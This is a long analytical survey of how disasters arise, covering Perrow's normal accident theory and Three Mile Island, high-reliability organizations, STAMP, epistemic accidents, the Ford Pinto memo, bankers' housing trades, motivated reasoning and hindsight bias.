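Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters as experts who do much better, since their stated chances of rain match how often it rains. Forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn whether they were right. The rating agencies also made thousands of similar predictions, but until 2007 they learned mostly from years in which house prices rose.

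## Complexity and tight coupling: normal accident theory

The rating agencies shared one large error, but some accidents seem to happen without one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and that more warnings and safeguards cannot prevent this. He called the result a *normal accident*, or system accident. By "normal" he meant inevitable, not frequent. If Perrow is right, even the most skilled and careful operators of these technologies will eventually have a serious accident.

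### Complexity and coupling

Perrow classified systems by two properties. The first, *interactive complexity*, is how much parts can affect one another in unplanned or invisible ways. When a machine on an assembly line breaks, the trouble visibly passes to the next machine. But a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can show up where nobody is looking for it.

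*Tight coupling* means that a system has little slack. Its steps must follow a fixed order without delay, and there are few substitutes if something breaks, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can take the class if a teacher falls ill.

The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, also by Perrow, reproduces his chart of the two properties. Some of his examples are:

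| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam failure can also kill thousands of people, but engineers can usually understand why the dam is failing, even if they can't stop it in time.

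Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. They need central control because events move too fast for debate and only the people at the top of the organization see the whole system. But the people closest to the equipment also need discretion, since only they can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organization could have both. Either approach can fail. Operators at Three Mile Island did damage by following their training, while those at Chernobyl did damage partly by departing from their plan.

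### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979:

1. *The main pumps stop.* Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor, shut down. Water had probably leaked into the air lines controlling some valves, as it had at least twice before.
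2. *Closed valves block the backup.* Emergency pumps started, but a valve on each of their two lines was closed, possibly since a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and the operator missed the other.
3. *A relief valve sticks open.* The reactor's water heated up and expanded, so a relief valve opened to release pressure. The reactor then shut itself down, but its fuel continued to give off heat. The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds and didn't. A panel light showed that the power holding it open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.
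4. *The operators cut the cooling water.* After about two minutes, safety pumps automatically began adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within a few minutes the operators had cut this to less than 100.
5. *The core overheats.* Water continued to escape through the relief valve until someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. By then the top of the core was out of the water.

The most harmful step in the Three Mile Island accident was the operators' decision to drain water from a reactor that needed more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that regulates pressure. As pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The pressurizer gauge therefore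 rose while the core was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill up, because that makes pressure hard to control, so they drained water from the reactor.

There were other clues, but more than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. The pipe below the relief valve was far too hot, a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the staff were used to high readings.

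More than half of the core melted. The NRC reports that the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects, so the accident was not a catastrophe, though it could have become one.

Perrow counts four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. He may overstate how much had to go wrong. Investigators found that the blocked emergency pumps, which the operators noticed after eight minutes, added to the confusion but otherwise made no significant difference. A stuck valve, a misleading gauge and bad training were nearly enough to cause the accident.

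### The warnings before the accident

Perrow's own article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), contains the best evidence against calling the accident unforeseeable. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor. The operators cut the cooling water when they saw the pressurizer level rise, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was at only 9 percent power, and its operators found the fault before it damaged the core.

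An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo stalled in the customer service department, where staff worried more about overfilling the pressurizer than about uncovering the core. When a colleague asked the responsible manager about it at a water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately described almost the same sequence of events. Babcock & Wilcox replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

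Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. American plants sent regulators about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and operators could not have remembered every instruction that might result from those reports. Even if they had, they would still have needed to recognize which kind of accident they were in.

That explains why a company might lose a memo, but it doesn't show that the accident was unpreventable. The engineers' advice concerned a single action and would have fitted on one page, and Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent it to all the plants after the accident. Perrow could make the weaker claim that if this accident had been prevented, some other combination of failures would eventually have caused one, perhaps one that nobody had predicted. The theory's founding case can't settle that claim, because it was partly a communication failure.

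### Counting the combinations

The weaker claim gets some support from arithmetic. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples:

| Parts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

A system of 100 parts has so many possible combinations of three parts that an engineer who studied one an hour, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 81 years to study them all.

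Now suppose that each of the 100 parts is out of order 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that three particular parts are out at once is only one in a million. But the chance that at least three of the 100 are out is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

- 1 − 0.366 − 0.370 − 0.185 ≈ 0.08

Some set of three parts is therefore out of order about 8 percent of the time. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless because most parts don't interact, so the figure is a poor measure of accident risk. But it does show that designers can't dismiss combinations of faults just because each combination is very unlikely.

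Engineers can reduce the number of combinations they need to check by isolating groups of parts from one another. If they divide the 100 parts into ten isolated groups of ten, only 450 pairs and 1,200 triples remain.

### When safety devices cause accidents

Adding one safety device to a system of 100 parts creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples of parts that could interact. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which partly melted down in 1966. A piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

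Backups can also share a flaw, as the credit ratings did. Dulac and colleagues cite an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. Security software can have a similar weakness. Kroll and colleagues mention that in 2024 a badly formatted update to a popular security tool crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

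Backups can change people's behavior too. Workers may check less carefully if they know someone else will check again, and managers may run a plant faster because they believe backups protect it. NASA's confidence in Challenger's second O-ring is an example.

The failures that safety devices prevent rarely become famous, so none of this shows that the devices do more harm than good overall. Backups work well against random faults in separate parts but poorly against design errors.

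### The disasters that Perrow excluded

Perrow did not apply the theory to every disaster in a complicated system, though readers often do. He writes of Challenger, Chernobyl, the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez and the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India: "None of these were truly system accidents." Designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in every case, whereas in his ideal example of a system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong.

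The theory also leaves out slow harm. *Book Review*, a discussion of Perrow's book hosted on an Ohio University site, points out that he excludes the pollution from burning fossil fuels because it is diffuse and not an accident. The same reasoning excludes leaded gasoline and CFCs. The 2008 financial crisis fits the theory better because the banks were tightly coupled, but the mistaken ratings were not a small failure.

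The remaining cases are Three Mile Island, several close calls at other reactors, and accidents involving chemical plants, aircraft and ships. Some killed people, but none was a catastrophe by Perrow's own account. He explains that a catastrophe requires many further conditions, such as a large amount of poison, an unfavorable wind and a crowd nearby. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal but happened in luckier circumstances. Perrow's explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence for catastrophic normal accidents consists mostly of near misses.

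Perrow considers avoidable accidents far more common than normal accidents, and he blames them on pressure to produce, investigations by people with an interest in blaming the operators, and the ability of companies to leave the public with the costs. These are failures of motivation and communication, so greater competence would not necessarily correct them. Tight coupling still helps explain why an ordinary mistake can spread too fast for anyone to correct.

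### High-reliability organizations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead for organizations that ran hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called *high-reliability organizations*.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features such organizations are supposed to share, including backup channels of communication, constant training, a strong safety culture and a habit of learning from near misses. These organizations also have a way to handle the conflict Perrow described between central and local control. An aircraft carrier's crew normally follows the chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

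In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that this answer works only in special cases. A sailor can safely abort a landing because the sky around an aircraft carrier is usually empty. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing to avoid one hazard have come dangerously close to planes taking off from a crossing runway, because they made the decision without being able to see the whole system.

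Another problem is that the Berkeley team studied only organizations with good records, so it couldn't tell whether those with worse records had the same habits. Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and hadn't. An airline system with 25,000 flights a day could meet that standard even if it lost a plane every day.

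The organizations were also unusual. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote that the organizations' members knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing," which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity. Safety was also nearly their main purpose. A peacetime aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather, whereas a chemical company that stopped production whenever it had doubts would lose customers.

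The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which protects submarines against flooding, comes closest to being an organization that puts safety first. Leveson and colleagues report that no submarine was lost through hull failure in the program's first 45 years. But the navy has no competitors, and it has still made exceptions. Kroll and colleagues recount that the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had returned to sea after the navy cut safety work from its overhaul.

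### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records on American nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favor the Berkeley researchers, because the armed forces had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents, and no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by mistake.

Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

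In January 1968 a B-52 bomber with four hydrogen bombs on board crashed near a radar station at Thule, Greenland. The air force kept a bomber circling there to prevent false alarms. If the station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If the plane had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, commanders might have wrongly concluded that an attack had begun.

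Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted these events better. He also extended the theory, arguing that military units often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons because they had interests of their own, such as protecting their reputations.

Leveson and colleagues object that the same record could show either luck or effective defenses, since something stopped every one of these events. Sixty years without an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't settle the matter either, because by the rule of three it rules out only an average risk above about 5 percent a year. But the close calls do count against the stronger Berkeley claim that good organization can keep such events from arising. In the Wisconsin case, one man's quick thinking mattered more than the design of the alarm system.

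### Tests on oil refineries

Case studies can't show whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than others. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf noted that hardly anyone had tested this since Perrow's book. Refineries are suitable for such a test because there are many of them, they do similar work, and US law requires them to report accidental releases of hazardous substances above a set amount.

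According to Perrow, an earlier study of the industry by Wolf and Eli Berniker supported the theory. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) then examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He compared the resources available to each refinery with its number of accidental releases and found a statistically significant relationship (*p* = 0.01). Chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in a hundred.

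This is better evidence than another anecdote, but it supports only part of the theory. A reportable leak isn't a catastrophe, and most leaks probably have a simple cause, such as a worn seal, which Perrow would not count as a system accident. Poorly funded refineries may also have older equipment. Wolf suggests that tight coupling can result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the technology. If so, some of the risk that Perrow considered built into refineries comes from choices their owners could reverse.

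### Measuring complexity and refuting "inevitable"

Perrow gave examples of complexity and coupling but no way to measure them. He placed whole industries on his chart by judgment, and admitted in the book that he might have judged partly by how often each industry had system accidents. If he did, the chart can't also be evidence that complexity causes accidents.

Leveson and colleagues add that the chart predicts accidents poorly. Airliners are in the most dangerous cell and have very few accidents, while mining, which Perrow considered less prone to system accidents, has historically been very dangerous. They also point out that manufacturing, which Perrow rated low, includes dangerous refineries and chemical plants, but this is unfair because he put chemical plants next to nuclear reactors. Perrow could reply that his theory concerns only system accidents, while most mining deaths have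 simpler causes. That is correct, but it makes the theory harder to test, because someone has to decide which accidents count as system accidents.

The word "inevitable" causes a similar difficulty. Suppose that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down each year, and that the world runs 400 reactors for 30 years, or 12,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one meltdown is:

- 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

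Given enough time, the chance of an accident approaches 100 percent in any system whose risk isn't zero, including a dam. Perrow needs the stronger claim that effort can't push the risk in complex, tightly coupled systems below some troubling level.

Aviation is evidence against that claim. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that the growth of air travel guaranteed catastrophic accidents every month, though he granted that flying had become very safe. In 2017, airlines worldwide had no fatal passenger jet crashes. Perrow also acknowledged that people can make a system safer by loosening its coupling, as air traffic controllers did when they introduced rules for keeping planes apart. Nuclear plants may improve in the same way, so the theory is more convincing as a warning about particular designs than as a judgment of whole industries.

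### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson thinks both schools misunderstand what causes accidents, because they look for parts or people that failed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, apparently without any part failing. Its legs sent a brief signal when they unfolded, as the engineers expected. The software took this signal to mean that the lander had touched down, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air.

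Her alternative, called STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst lists the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between planes, and identifies which people or devices are supposed to maintain each one. The analyst then asks what model of the system each controller uses and what feedback would correct errors in it. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed the relief valve was closed, and the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position.

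This approach offers more options than adding backups. Engineers can remove a dangerous material, simplify a design or separate its parts. Leveson and Perrow largely agree on these remedies, but Leveson's team is more optimistic that designers can do enough.

Leveson and colleagues have used STAMP on spacecraft, missile defense and outpatient surgery. In a simulation of a NASA program, pressure to work faster shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent and made the design much less safe. Showing that STAMP works better than its rivals would require comparing accident rates in organizations that use it with rates in similar organizations that don't.

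### Accidents from reasonable beliefs

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, accepts that normal accidents exist but argues that Perrow missed another kind of unavoidable accident. An *epistemic accident* happens because engineers relied on a false belief that they had good reasons to hold.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant fell to her death. Boeing had divided the plane's skin into 10-inch panels with reinforcing straps so that a tear would open one small flap and stop. It had tested this design by driving blades into a pressurized fuselage. It had also put half a fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles, twice the number planned for the plane's life, and found no major cracks.

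But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha plane was 19 years old, and salt water had seeped into gaps where the glue had failed. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into a single crack too long for the straps to stop.

No complicated chain of failures was involved, so Perrow's theory doesn't cover this accident. Downer draws several contrasts:

| Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents |
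|---|---|
| More likely in complex, tightly coupled systems | More likely in highly innovative systems |
| Unlikely to happen again in the same way | Likely to happen again until engineers find the cause |
| Teach engineers little | Show engineers that a theory is wrong |

The Aloha case fits Downer's account less well than he suggests. The industry knew that some early 737s had badly glued skins that tended to crack, and official investigators criticized the airline's maintenance. Downer answers that inspectors reasonably expected cracks to grow slowly enough to catch. CFCs before 1974 are arguably a clearer example of what he describes. If his account is right, the most capable people may face more of these accidents than others, because they build the new things.

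### Hazards that people already knew about

Kroll and colleagues, who mainly seek lessons for AI, argue that people knew of the hazards before Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Challenger and similar disasters, but social, political and economic pressures prevented them from acting. They reject the common view that disasters are freak results of complexity.

Silicon Valley Bank is one example. Its risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would lower the value of the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors withdrew their money.

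This agrees with most of the cases that Perrow excluded, and with the memos before Three Mile Island. But Kroll and colleagues chose well-known disasters to illustrate their lessons, so their cases can't show what share of all disasters had known hazards. They also wrongly report that investigators found no departure from procedure at Chernobyl, where the operators had broken the 15-rod limit.

Engineers can also know about a hazard without foreseeing the accident it will cause. Kroll and colleagues themselves stress that safe parts can make an unsafe system. An engineer may know that a valve sometimes sticks without knowing what the gauges will show when it does. At Babcock & Wilcox, however, engineers knew about both the valve and the gauge, and had seen the combination mislead a crew eighteen months earlier.

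## Honest error and incentive-driven indifference

The Babcock & Wilcox manager who let the warning about stuck valves stall may have misunderstood it, or may not have thought it worth the trouble. It is hard to tell which after a disaster, because people who didn't care have an incentive to say they didn't know. Better evidence comes from what they wrote and did before anyone was assigning blame.

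### Degrees of blame in law

Courts have to answer this question routinely, and American criminal law distinguishes several states of mind. The definitions below follow the Model Penal Code of 1962, except for willful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in 2011. Suppose that the brakes on a company's bus fail and passengers die:

- *Negligence*: the person was unaware of a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The manager never thought to have the brakes inspected.
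- *Recklessness*: the person knew of a serious, unjustified risk and ignored it. A mechanic said that the brakes might fail, and the manager sent the bus out anyway.
- *Willful blindness*: the person strongly suspected the truth and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The manager suspected that the brakes were worn out and canceled the inspection so that there would be no report.
- *Knowledge*: the person was practically certain of the harm. The manager knew that the brakes no longer worked and sent the bus down a mountain road.

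Negligence is a foresight failure that the person should have avoided. Some foresight failures, such as that of the chemists who developed CFCs in 1928, are not even negligent. Recklessness and knowledge are motivation failures. Willful blindness is chosen ignorance, and courts generally punish it like knowledge.

The ladder works less well for large organizations. Any big car maker is practically certain that some people will die in its cars, yet nobody thinks selling cars is murder. Blame depends on whether the company gave those deaths enough weight. Knowledge can also be scattered among employees, so that no single person knows enough to be reckless.

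### Two accounts of corporate disaster

According to one account, companies cause disasters because they are *amoral calculators*. Their managers know that breaking a safety rule could kill people, compare the cost with the profit, and go ahead if the profit is larger. Vaughan's account of Challenger is the main alternative. As Barkett and colleagues summarize it, the people who approved the launch were competent and experienced, and sincerely believed it was safe. Their organization had given them information and ways of thinking that supported this belief.

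Barkett and colleagues call the amoral calculator the more comfortable explanation, presumably because it suggests that replacing a few bad people would solve the problem. That may be a reason to distrust the explanation, but it isn't evidence against it. Some companies clearly do calculate. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test, which nobody could have done by honest mistake.

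Most cases are less clear. For example, the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies attributes the 737 MAX crashes to flaws that management knew about and downplayed, while Barkett and colleagues use the same crashes to illustrate how an organization can drift into disaster without anyone acting in bad faith. Each reading fits some of the people involved. Boeing's chief project engineer said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, but other employees had agreed to play down MCAS outside the company.

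### The Ford Pinto memo

The most famous amoral calculation is a memo about the Ford Pinto, a small car from the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that Ford had worked out that paying for burn victims would be cheaper than an $11 improvement to each car. The calculation was real. Two Ford analysts had written it in 1973:

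- benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 burned vehicles × $700 ≈ $49.5 million
- costs: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

But the analysts wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator, to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. They were not deciding how to build the Pinto, which had been on sale since 1970. The 12.5 million vehicles were all the cars and light trucks the industry sold in a year. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, not Ford's estimate of what it would pay in a lawsuit.

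The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of the popular story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. *Mother Jones* had put the deaths at 500 or more, but Schwartz cited federal records of 27 deaths in Pintos that caught fire after rear-end collisions. A columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto who had repeated the story of the exploding Pintos later acknowledged perpetuating an inaccuracy.

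Every safety regulator has to compare lives with money, so doing it isn't in itself a sign of indifference. In Ford's calculation, the rule would have been worth its cost if preventing a death was worth more than about $690,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation now uses a figure of more than $13 million. By current standards, then, both Ford's analysts and the government gave the deaths too little weight.

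The memo had no bearing on the Pinto's design, but that doesn't clear Ford. Before the car went on sale, Ford crash-tested prototypes and saw their fuel tanks leak, yet it left out inexpensive fixes. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against the company, largely on this evidence. A year earlier, an Indiana jury had acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers. According to the law professor Richard Epstein, the court had moved that trial to a small town some fifty miles away because of the danger of local prejudice.

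Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They describe the Pinto as a routine outcome of work by separate parts of the company, which is close to Vaughan's account. But the absence of a decision doesn't show that everyone was ignorant, because a company can sell a dangerous car without ever deciding to, even when some of its engineers know about the danger.

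### Where the bankers put their own money

An amoral calculator knows more than he admits, so he should at least protect himself. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this on people who worked with mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. If they knew that house prices were about to crash, they should have sold their own homes, or at least not bought more.

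Cheng and colleagues picked 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the list of people attending an industry conference in January 2006. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not follow home builders, and with 400 lawyers outside real estate. Public records showed which homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010. In 2005, near the peak of the boom:

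| Per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought another home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

After adjusting for age and the number of homes already owned, the difference in purchases was statistically significant between the managers and the analysts, but not between the managers and the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York. Measured against keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, the managers' trading did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, the opposite of what one would expect if the sellers had knowingly been selling bad securities before a crash.

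The managers' incomes had also grown faster, so they may have bought homes simply because they could afford them. But if they had seen the crash coming, they should have expected to lose their bonuses and bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and they didn't. They also borrowed about the same share of the price as the analysts did, so they weren't leaving more of the risk to their lenders.

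This is good evidence that most of these managers did not expect a national crash, but much weaker evidence about what they thought of the securities they handled. They were not subprime borrowers, and a trader could have believed that a particular pool of loans was terrible while expecting prices in his own neighborhood to keep rising. Cheng and colleagues mention emails, uncovered in lawsuits, in which people who issued CDOs derided mortgage securities as garbage. The researchers also could not see the managers' other investments, some of which may have been bets against housing, although such bets were difficult to make.

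Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 95 large American banks. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times his annual pay. By the end of 2008, they had lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half their value, though the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares, and a search of the records for several common kinds of hedging found none. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake performed somewhat worse.

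The main weakness of this evidence is that it starts at the end of 2006. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that, from 2000 until the banks failed, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received a total of about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both teams came out well ahead despite their losses at the end.

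Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, found that the more shares a bank's top five executives had sold before house prices peaked in mid-2006, the worse the bank did in the crisis. Among the banks most exposed to the housing boom, a one-standard-deviation increase in these sales was associated with stock returns 13 percentage points lower. Sales by lower officers and independent directors, who presumably knew less, had no significant relationship with later returns. Akin and colleagues conclude that the top executives knew their banks were taking excessive risks. Alternatively, shares in the most aggressive banks may have risen fastest, giving their executives more reason to sell.

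These findings are compatible. An executive may suspect that his bank is taking unusual risks and sell some shares, but keep the rest because he doesn't expect a collapse. That would be closer to recklessness than to knowledge or innocent error.

Even an executive who never sold a share may have been indifferent to everyone except his shareholders. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Was the Financial Crisis Anticipated?* explains that deposit insurance and bailouts can make excessive risk rational for a bank, because taxpayers bear part of the loss. A chief executive's losses can show that he hoped the gamble would pay off, but not whether he cared what happened to other people if it didn't.

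### Motivated reasoning

In both accounts of disaster, people first form a belief and then act on it. In *motivated reasoning*, however, what people want affects what they believe, so an incentive can produce a sincere mistake. The Soviet reactor designers may have come to believe that the dangerous conditions would never occur, partly because that belief spared them an expensive redesign.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff measured the effect by pairing 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both students in each pair read the same 27 pages of evidence, then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading them. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The outcome counted toward their grades.

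The students also earned a reward for guessing the judge's award accurately, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Even so, plaintiffs in the ordinary version of the experiment guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, a large gap given that the judge had actually awarded $30,560. Before guessing, another group had to list the weaknesses in their own case:

| | Ordinary version | Listed own weaknesses |
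|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a repeat of a related experiment from 1995, with largely similar results.

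The 1997 experiment involved only 49 pairs of students arguing over grades, which is very different from engineers deciding whether to launch a rocket. But the students had held their roles for less than an afternoon, while Robert Kehoe worked for the lead industry for decades and nobody made him list the weaknesses in his case. If a bias can appear so quickly and with so little at stake, it is at least plausible that Kehoe believed most of what he said.

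Motivated reasoning also makes the legal grades of fault harder to apply. A manager who has convinced himself that a danger isn't real is no longer aware of it, so he may be only negligent. A more honest colleague who admits the danger and goes ahead is reckless, even though passengers are no safer with the first manager.

### Classifying the cases

The table below classifies the main cases by the three kinds of failure, including a few cases that did too little damage to count as catastrophes. "Disputed" means that the evidence allows a reasonable case for sincere error.

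| Case | Foresight failure | Communication failure | Motivation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Effects of small doses | – | Sales after 1925 without independent research (sincerity disputed) |
| CFCs | Ozone loss, until 1974 | – | Manufacturers' resistance after 1974 (disputed) |
| Thalidomide | Birth defects | Reports of nerve damage | Slow response to those reports (disputed) |
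| Heart drugs tested in CAST | Deaths from the drugs | Unpublished lorcainide trial | Industry influence on experts (disputed) |
| Vioxx | Heart attacks, until 2000 | – | Continued sales until 2004 (disputed) |
| Cane toads | Deaths of native predators | Froggatt's warning | – |
| Sparrow campaign | – | Zhu Xi's warning | – |
| Aral Sea | Salt storms | Scientists' warnings of side effects | Loss of the sea itself |
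| Castle Bravo | Reaction of lithium-7 | – | – |
| Three Mile Island | – | Engineers' memo | – |
| Chernobyl | Original reactor design | Operators' ignorance of the rod effect | Designers' inaction after 1983 (disputed) |
| Challenger | – | Engineers' objections | Launch under schedule pressure (disputed) |
| 2008 financial crisis | Defaults across the country | Early warnings, such as Rajan's | Sale of doubtful securities (disputed) |
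| Boeing 737 MAX | Effects of the MCAS redesign | Ten-second simulator test | Effort to avoid pilot training (disputed) |

The Aral Sea is the clearest motivation failure because Soviet experts openly argued that irrigation was worth more than the sea. People rarely make such arguments when they expect to be condemned for it, so the lack of similar statements in the other cases is weak evidence of innocence. Motives may also be in dispute for only some of the people involved. Nobody doubts that Chernobyl's operators were ignorant of the rod effect, but there is disagreement about how far the designers had convinced themselves that it didn't matter.

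### Why the difference matters

Information cures ignorance but not indifference. Suppose that a company can earn $10 million from a product that has a 5 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $50 million, so the company shouldn't sell it. It might do so for either of two reasons:

- *It is ignorant.* It cares fully about the harm but thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, so it expects only $1 million of harm. Telling it the true figure is enough to stop the sale.
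- *It is indifferent.* It knows the true figure but gives harm to others a tenth of the proper weight, so $50 million of harm counts as $5 million. More information changes nothing, but having to pay for the damage would stop the sale.

Liability for the damage would not directly stop the ignorant company, because the company expects to pay only $1 million. Liability might give it a reason to investigate, but if courts punish known dangers much more severely than unknown ones, a company may prefer not to run the test.

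Doctors who gave encainide and flecainide to patients like those in CAST made an honest error. They were trying to save lives, so they largely stopped once the results came out. By contrast, the experts who had already accepted the loss of the Aral Sea would probably not have changed their plans if they had been given a more accurate forecast of its water level.

Motivated reasoning is harder to correct than simple ignorance, because people who want a product to be safe can find fault with any evidence that it isn't. The Vioxx investigators' belief that naproxen protected the heart may be an example. Once a product is on sale, liability can make this worse by making it more expensive to admit the danger. It helps to give the decision to someone with nothing to gain from a particular answer, such as Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA.

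## Hindsight, outcome bias and the uncounted successes

Knowing how a disaster ended can lead even someone with nothing to gain to misjudge the experts behind it. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was (*hindsight bias*) and to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out (*outcome bias*). A history made up of disasters also leaves out all the times when experts took similar risks and nothing went wrong.

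### Experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). In one experiment, students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Fischhoff chose this war because the students were unlikely to know who had won. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one, although only the British victory had happened.

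| Outcome | Average estimate by students told nothing | Average estimate by students told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

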